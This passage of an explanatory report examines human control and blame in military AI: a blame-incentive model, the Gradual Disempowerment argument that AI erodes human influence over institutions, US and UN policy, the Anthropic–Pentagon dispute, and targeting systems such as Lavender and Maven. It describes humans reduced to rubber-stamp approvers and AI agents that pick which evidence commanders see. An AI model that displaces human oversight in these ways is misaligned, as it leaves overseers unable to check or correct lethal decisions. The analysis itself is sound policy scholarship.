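| Full human control | 0.05 × 100 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Full autonomy | 0.04 × 100 × 0.9 = 3.6 | *G* | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Nominal approval | 0.04 × 100 × 0.3 = 1.2 | *G* − 1 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Nominal approval that investigators see through | 0.04 × 100 × 0.9 = 3.6 | *G* − 1 | −2.6 | 0.4 |

If investigators accept the signature at face value, nominal approval is the official's best option at both values of *G*. It is better than full autonomy no matter how valuable speed is, because signing lowers the official's payoff by 1 but reduces blame by 2.4.

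If investigators ask how long the operator had and what she could see, and conclude that she never had a real choice, the official's share of the blame rises to 0.9 and the signature no longer protects him. He then narrowly prefers full human control at *G* = 2 and prefers full autonomy at *G* = 5, with the switch at *G* = 2.1. Better investigations remove his reason to pretend that a person is in control, but whether he gives that person real control or none depends on the value of speed.

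Investigators would also have to detect nominal approval fairly consistently. Nominal approval remains the official's best choice until they detect it in about 54% of cases at *G* = 2, or 58% at *G* = 5.

The official's 0.9 share of the blame under full autonomy matters just as much. If he could shift enough blame to the manufacturer or the machine to bring his share below 0.55, full autonomy would be better for him than even a signature that nobody questions. Laboratory experiments can test how far people can shift blame by delegating.

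Keeping a person in control isn't necessarily good for the victims either. At *G* = 2, with investigators who see through nominal approval, fear of blame leads the official to choose full human control even though the machine makes fewer errors. The expected harm is then 5 instead of 4.

The model leaves out a good deal. A real weapon involves ministers, generals, contractors and lawyers, each hoping someone else will be blamed. Operators may object too, and a pilots' union could refuse to let its members sign for decisions they cannot check. The official in the model is never blamed for being slow, but a general whose soldiers die while an operator reviews a decision will have to answer for the delay. The model also omits law and conscience. It assumes that errors are independent and that a person and a machine cannot catch each other's mistakes, although the usual argument for human review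 is that they can. *G* stays fixed, whereas in a war it would rise as soon as the enemy automated.

### Two opposed predictions

Two accounts of AI from 2025 differ on whether the pressure to be fast or the consequences of mistakes will matter more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will take decades. Their argument is about how quickly people adopt AI, so they hold that it applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene.

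Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most serious. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety already limits the speed of adoption, and that regulators often enforce the limit. But the sepsis tool is weak evidence of accountability pressure, because a hospital has reason to distrust software that misses most cases even if nobody would be blamed for them.

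Their argument about competition is more directly relevant to blame. Like American meatpackers and steamboat owners in the past, companies race to cut safety when somebody else bears the cost. Inspections, liability and labelling can make the companies bear it themselves, and then "the race goes away". They cite Cruise, a driverless-car company that deployed more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence.

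Narayanan and Kapoor don't put much faith in human approval, however. They expect that requiring a person to review every action would either turn that person into a rubber stamp or make the system lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a system can access. In nuclear plants, they say, narrow automated tools handle the high-speed parts while humans control the whole. That human control depends heavily on the gauges, as Three Mile Island shows.

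oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The same caution applies to accountability. Ten years of careful hospital procurement would not prove that hospitals will stay careful once the software is cheaper and better than their staff.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect humans to lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxpayers has to keep them productive, and one that depends on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over the work, these constraints weaken. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that don't, and states that rely on humans for defence fall behind those that give AI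 more power.

In their view, laws that require human oversight are mostly stopgaps. The more value people give up by following such a law, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and one country's restraint helps little if other countries don't hold back. Parliaments and oversight boards might remain in place while politicians rely on AI to tell them what to legislate and even what the law is.

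If they are right, the bodies that assign blame will weaken too. Companies can use their profits from AI to lobby against regulation. A state that relies on taxes from those companies has less need to please voters. Officials can answer questions from a committee, but checking an AI system's decisions may take more AI. In the model, *G* rises while the share of blame that reaches the official falls, and both changes favour full autonomy.

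Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument about the future, not a measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues also say little about markets punishing carelessness, as happened to Cruise. They do suggest things to measure, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

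Both accounts expect change to be gradual, and both doubt that a rule requiring human approval will preserve much control. A slow start would therefore not tell them apart, and neither would operators who approve everything in seconds. The following evidence would:

| What to look at | If law and liability prevail | If competition prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | High-stakes uses stay years behind low-stakes ones, especially where a regulator can withdraw a licence or a court can award damages | The delay shrinks as rivals automate, even where the law has not changed |
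| Response to accidents | Careless companies lose customers or licences, and regulators tighten the rules | Companies and states find exemptions, or loosen the rules to keep up with rivals |
| What people do | They approve fewer single actions, but they monitor systems and sometimes stop them | They keep their titles and signatures, but change fewer and fewer outcomes |
| Strict organisations | They keep up with their competitors | They lose ground or relax their oversight |

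Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, so evidence about weapons cannot refute it. War also lacks most of what the argument relies on, since an army cannot sue its enemy or take away its licence for automating too soon. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, human control should erode early in war, and fastest where seconds matter and the other side has already automated. Armies would still require human approval but no longer allow enough time for it. Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong, at least about war, if armies kept up slow and careful human review against a faster enemy. Accountability pressure would plausibly explain this if the officers with the most to lose from a wrongful strike also insisted on the review.

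## What weapons policies and treaty talks require of humans

Governments have mostly not required a person to approve each attack. Their policies on autonomous weapons usually call for human judgment earlier, such as when engineers design a weapon or a commander decides to launch it. Commitments on nuclear weapons are stricter. When officials and diplomats explain why they want a person involved, they only sometimes cite blame.

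### Human judgment in the American directive

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates.

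The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapon systems. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly US defence act, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive calls for "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, rather than manual control.

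Suppose a commander studies an area of desert, concludes that only enemy tanks are moving there, and releases a drone to hunt them for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, although nobody looks at the tanks before the drone hits them. The drone must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator.

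The directive also says that the controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and that trained operators must be able to switch functions on and off. These rules make nominal approval less likely, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. Most autonomous weapons do, with exceptions mainly for defence against fast attacks. The directive would treat some typical weapons as follows:

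| Weapon | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Autonomous, but exempt because it uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
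| A drone that searches an area and destroys any armoured vehicle it finds | Senior review before development and again before fielding |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Outside the directive, unless it counts as part of a weapon system |

The line between a missile and a drone can blur in combat. In a hypothetical scenario from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to strike a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be liable, through command responsibility, for violations of the laws of war during that search.

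The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve a reviewed weapon twice, before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first approval, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. They have to verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed it, and, before fielding, that tests were realistic. If an approved drone later destroyed a minibus, an inquiry could start with these officials. The directive therefore gives a few senior people, far removed from the operator, a personal reason to be careful.

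Any of the four officials may also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a similar provision but did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another clause still requires legal reviews.

The 2023 version also loosened other rules. In 2012, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior review only if it protected a base or vehicle with people in it. The exemption now also covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The older directive stated that a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact with its operator must not choose new targets by itself. The newer one omits this rule, but a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would still be autonomous and need review. These changes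 were modest. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

### Whether the directive has held anything back

Reviewers can refuse a weapon, and the directive's flow chart includes the outcome "Do not develop or field the system." But the Pentagon does not publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have refused a weapon, delayed it or sent it back for redesign.

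The directive could slow automation even if officials never refused an approval. A programme manager who leaves target selection to an operator avoids two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's busiest officials. Some weapons run with more human involvement than they technically need. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but Just Security reports that operators still largely piloted them until the final dive. The directive may explain this, but so might the military's distrust of the software.

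Congress has gradually demanded more information. In the defence act for 2024, it required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 added yearly reports, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Basumallik and colleagues explain that under the act for 2026, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon and give its reasons. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

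This is political accountability in Bovens's sense, since the committees can question the officials and impose consequences on them. It also applies before anyone has died. But it concerns the decision to develop or field a weapon, so an official who satisfies Congress has no added reason to give operators more time during an attack.

### Pressure to loosen the rules, and to tighten them

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its users intend. Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

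On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and there was no news of a new version by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

The memorandum's "Accountability" section makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting civil liberties. It covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention deaths caused by autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, the memorandum attributes public trust in the military to an unbroken chain of command and accountability from the democratic process down to the troops. On that view, the main threat to accountability is anyone outside the chain who can interfere with it.

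Lawmakers moved the other way the same month. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027. The draft would write the existing review process into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets and a database of failures and near misses.

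The phrase about ultimate responsibility resembles a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that he wanted humans to retain authority over lethal force. The phrase alone might not achieve that, because it could turn commanders into moral crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little control over. The requirements to allow intervention and keep records would do more to preserve human authority. Records would help investigators work out what an operator could have known, which would make it harder for her superiors to use her approval to avoid blame.

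Liang notes that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it is broader in one way, because it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive could then cover software like the program that recommended a strike to the Australian commander. The committees approved the two versions in June, but neither was law yet. In late October, Allison McManus was still arguing in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on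 Military Use of AI* that lawmakers should put strong safeguards in the act.

### Britain and China

Britain's policy resembles the American one. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time, or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry's principles explicitly include accountability, which requires that someone be clearly responsible for an AI system and its results.

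In the same year, China told the UN talks that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it. China's position sounds stricter than the American one, but it might therefore prohibit very little.

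### Nuclear weapons

The United States has made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

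These are political commitments that a later president could drop. Biden's 2024 rules on AI in national security included a ban on removing the human from nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the White House rescinded his memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance", which probably included that ban. This does not mean that the Trump administration plans to automate a launch.

Legislation would be harder to undo. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang points out that the draft omits a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.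 A president could therefore make the final decision but rely on software for much of what they know about the options.

### The UN talks

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members took up the subject in 2013 and later set up a group of government experts to work on it.

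In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is close to the slogan from the IBM training course, and it has the same limitation. A state could follow the principle by naming a colonel who will answer for a drone, even if the drone chooses every target itself. Another principle is that there should be a responsible chain of human command and control, but neither specifies how much control the people in that chain must have.

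Supporters of a treaty hoped to go further at the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiations on a binding agreement. The legal news site Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations. Most governments at the conference argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions.

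The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, raised procedural objections, and cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The convention works by consensus, so objections from a few powerful members blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations.

On 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots thought the mandate too weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

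The delay matters because the members will still need consensus in 2028, when the United States and Russia could refuse the finished text unless it is voluntary. Unlike the 2019 principles, a binding requirement of meaningful human control would oblige a state to give people real control whether or not its officials feared being blamed. A voluntary requirement would again leave states to decide how much control is enough.

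Russia is right that the existing laws of war apply to every weapon, so a commander may not use an autonomous drone to attack civilians. But as Heller's ambulance case showed, an honest mistake is usually not a war crime, even when a soldier rather than a machine makes it. Supporters of a treaty could accept that existing law applies and still want new rules to prevent such mistakes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

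In early 2026, Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using the company's AI models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. Hegseth's policy of "any lawful use" conflicted with both limits. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them, but Anthropic refused, and months of negotiation failed.

In March, Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a status meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company.

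Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and Trump also accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

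The dispute was partly about who should decide. If Anthropic is right about reliability, a supplier that knows its product's weaknesses has good reason to rule out the most dangerous uses. But elected leaders and commanders answer for military operations, and a supplier's executives do not answer to voters. The White House memorandum of June 2026 takes the government's side by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or restrict its use, without the government's approval.

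In August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought it reasonable to see a risk in a supplier that refused these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

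The September ruling did not overturn the August one, because the two cases concerned different laws and the Washington court does not hear appeals from San Francisco. But the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of military contracts but free of the wider bans. The company said in September that it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

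Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets or whether a person must approve an attack. If tests showed that Anthropic's models made fewer targeting errors than soldiers, the company would need another reason to keep its limit on autonomous weapons, and accountability might be one.

### The reasons people give

The table lists the main positions and the reasons their supporters put first. Deciding which reasons came first was sometimes a matter of judgment, because official texts often give several without ranking them.

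| Position | Human role | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Judgment in the weapon's design and use | Reliability, law |
| "Any lawful use" and the June 2026 memorandum | Whatever the law and the chain of command require | Speed, command authority |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Supervision, with the ability to intervene | Accountability, reliability |
| British policy of 2022 | Involvement that suits the context | Accountability, law |
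| Chinese paper of 2022 | At least the ability to stop the weapon | Reliability, law |
| Nuclear commitments | A human decision to launch | Reliability |
| UN guiding principles of 2019 | Responsibility for decisions to use weapons | Accountability, law |
| Supporters of a treaty in 2026 | Meaningful human control | Law, dignity |
| The United States and Russia at the Review Conference | No new binding requirement | Existing law, defence interests |
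| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons using its models for now | Reliability |

Accountability is a main reason in three of the ten positions, reliability in five, and law in six. Dignity appears once, although it has influential supporters. The Red Cross, for example, has argued since 2021 that states should rule out autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it thinks leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is unethical.

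These counts probably understate how much blame matters, because officials have little reason to admit, for example, that they keep an operator so that someone other than the minister takes the blame. Directive 3000.09 is mostly about preventing failures and unintended attacks, but the officials who approve a weapon under it may be careful mainly because they fear an inquiry. Some treaty supporters also want new rules because they see an accountability gap.

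Still, the strictest commitments have little to do with accountability pressure, such as the prospect of a later trial or lost election. Only the nuclear commitments clearly call for a human decision every time, and the usual reason is that a false alarm or a software error could start a nuclear war.

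## What humans still decide in deployed weapons and targeting systems

Armed forces had weapons that could attack without a person approving each strike decades before the Pentagon wrote a policy about them. People still decide something about every system now in use, but the decision may be as specific as picking out a single tank or as broad as choosing a field where drones may destroy any target they recognise.

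### Older weapons that fire by themselves

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which navies fit to warships as a last defence against missiles. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic, and it then searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to the ship in less than seven seconds, so no sailor could sensibly approve each burst.

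The crew of Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, can choose between two modes. In one, an operator has to order each shot, and in the other, automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The US Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, and it can now also intercept missiles. Unlike incoming missiles, aircraft have people on board, as did the friendly planes that Patriots shot down in 2003.

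Israel's Harpy drone leaves people the least to do after launch. Its operators choose when and where it flies. It then circles until it detects an enemy radar's signal, and dives into the radar. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists other weapons that choose a final target within limits people set, including an American anti-ship missile that can pick out particular vessels in a group.

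The need for speed explains the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot well. It explains Harpy less well, since a person might have time to approve a strike while the drone circles. But Harpy's designers could do without a person to identify the target, because few things other than an air-defence radar emit that kind of signal. A radar crew can also switch off its radar at any moment, so the drone might lose the target while waiting for approval.

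All three weapons mainly target military equipment, so buyers had less reason to expect that a mistake would kill civilians. The low risk of blame may have helped these weapons gain acceptance.

Blame can also push commanders towards automation. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. The US Navy relieved the captain of command. It also faulted him for other ways in which the crew was unprepared, but other captains could see that leaving the gun on standby might end their careers as well as endanger their crews.

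People control these weapons mainly before an attack, when they decide whether to launch a Harpy or switch on a Phalanx. During an attack, the operator of a Patriot in automatic mode may have only seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft and stop the shot.

### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

Most attack drones in the Ukraine war have had a pilot who watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. Jamming breaks that link, often in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Ukrainian companies have responded with "last-mile" autonomy, in which software guides the drone through the end of the attack. TAF Drones, for example, sells a module that it says lets a drone hit its target precisely even if the link fails or the target moves.

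A drone pilot decides more when the software follows a tank the pilot has marked than when it may look for any tank nearby. Under the Pentagon's directive, the first kind of drone would count as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous, though both could carry the same camera and chip.

Engineers could make a drone abandon its attack when it loses contact with its pilot. Every strike would then have a pilot, but the enemy could defeat the drone with a jammer. Companies selling last-mile modules promise that the drone will continue its attack after losing contact. The wish to hit the target is enough to explain that choice, whether or not blame plays a part. Pilots probably remain where the link works because they still recognise targets better than a cheap onboard computer does.

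In a 2024 Ukrainian test, ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, with no one piloting them and killed at least two soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls this probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. The news came out only in 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area chosen for an attack.

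Whether anyone had meaningful human control over those deaths depends on what the Ukrainians knew about the field. If they had watched it for hours and seen only Russian soldiers, they could largely determine who would die by choosing where and when to launch. If they launched at a field nobody was watching, the software determined who died. Kokhanovskyy's remark doesn't show which they did, and he has a commercial interest in making such weapons sound effective.

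Ukraine reportedly ran the test only once, though it was short of soldiers and had strong reason to repeat a success. Fear of blame from its allies may have held it back, but so may the danger to its own troops or the lower cost of piloted drones.

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other drones believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying a New York Times report. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone had no link to an operator, and that the people who launched it had programmed it to destroy a category of target, propane tanks, but had not selected a victim.

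This is weaker evidence about machine targeting than it appears, because the drone killed those people by failing to clear a building, and piloted drones hit buildings too. If the investigators are right, the incident shows that Russia was willing to send a drone that no one was piloting into a city.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly jammed behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. Investigators can sometimes learn how a drone steered, as they did from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, but they may still not know who ordered the launch or what that person expected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for unforeseeable deaths caused by a drone that nobody was observing. If he is right, jamming both cuts off the pilot and lowers the commander's legal risk. That gives commanders less reason to insist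 on a pilot, although jamming alone is enough to explain why they do without one.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

Targeting software raises a different problem, because people formally approve the strikes. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, places both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems within the phases of a targeting cycle. Armies divide up the work differently, but for a lorry carrying rockets it might go like this:

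1. Drones, satellites and listening posts collect video, images and radio signals.
2. Software detects the lorry in the images and gives the detection a confidence score.
3. Other software combines the sources, perhaps linking the lorry to an intercepted call and a shed where it parked last week.
4. The software or an analyst nominates the lorry as a target.
5. Analysts review the nomination. They should check that the lorry is military, that it is still there and who is nearby.
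6. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill.
7. A lawyer advises the commander on whether the strike would be legal.
8. The commander approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information.

After the software nominates a lorry as a target, analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders review the nomination. If the software has confused the lorry with a similar one that delivers vegetables, all four groups may be reading the same mistaken file. Their approvals then add little protection unless at least one person goes back to the original video or finds evidence that the software did not supply.

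Checking a target takes time, and a commander can shorten every step after its nomination. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets can't cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping legally required precautions.

AI agents may also leave less for people to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A commander could tell such an agent in plain words that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would choose which cameras to use, redirect sensors if the evidence was poor, and resolve conflicts between sources. It might notice that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

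Davidovic argues that the agent takes over two parts of human judgment, taking the initiative and interpreting the evidence. By the time the commander sees a recommendation, the agent has already determined which facts it is based on. She concludes that human judgment becomes ineffective in that part of the process and that, for the foreseeable future, armies cannot justify using such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations.

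Commanders have always relied on staff to choose and interpret evidence, so reliance alone is not a reason to object to AI agents. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer why she ignored a report, and she knows she may have to answer for it. Davidovic's argument is most persuasive when nobody can reconstruct why an agent collected one piece of evidence and not another. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents, but the Pentagon promised in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop them for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

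### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used two targeting programs in Gaza that became widely known, Lavender and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks people by the threat they supposedly pose. Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings and other structures as targets.

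Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the Lavender system's lists without checking why it had picked someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure that the target was male (extract in Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024). Another source, B., told the magazine that verification took "just a few seconds" (Common Dreams).

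Sources said the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the program 90% accurate, according to Ynetnews. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people wrongly marked. An officer spending 20 seconds on each name would finish the list in about five and a half hours. Checking each person's sex would remove any women but leave every man the program had mistaken for a fighter.

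The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the IDF also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

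Both sides could be right about the rules, since an army can order independent checks and officers under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on them. But their accounts of what Lavender does conflict, because a program that scores people by how likely they are to be militants makes the sort of prediction that the army denies. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems, but concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

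If the sources are right, Lavender's reviewers mostly gave nominal approval. The demand for targets explains this better than fear of blame for civilian deaths. One intelligence officer said "they were always pressuring us" to provide more targets. Officers in that position face accountability pressure from superiors who will ask why they found so few targets. Like the captain of the Stark, they can get into trouble for doing too little.

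Human approval also let the army reply, once journalists began asking questions, that analysts, not software, identify targets. In Hood's terms, this reply is a presentational strategy, but it doesn't show that the army kept officers in the process for that purpose.

Less is known about how people reviewed Gospel's proposals. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* relays +972's report that the program generated targets "almost automatically". That phrase describes generating targets, not approving strikes, which Israel says a person must always do. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, an average of over 300 a day. The military says that Gospel selected many of them and helped to reduce civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Israel needed a great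 many reviews to approve that many strikes, but we can't tell from these totals how long each review took.

### Maven in Ukraine and Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American company Palantir that combines images, other data and possible targets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project and describes how it gained a large role in the war in Ukraine.

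From spring 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for Ukraine's forces to strike. The corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day, or about one every five and a half minutes. The Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that the United States was itself fighting Russia, and they often made the locations slightly imprecise.

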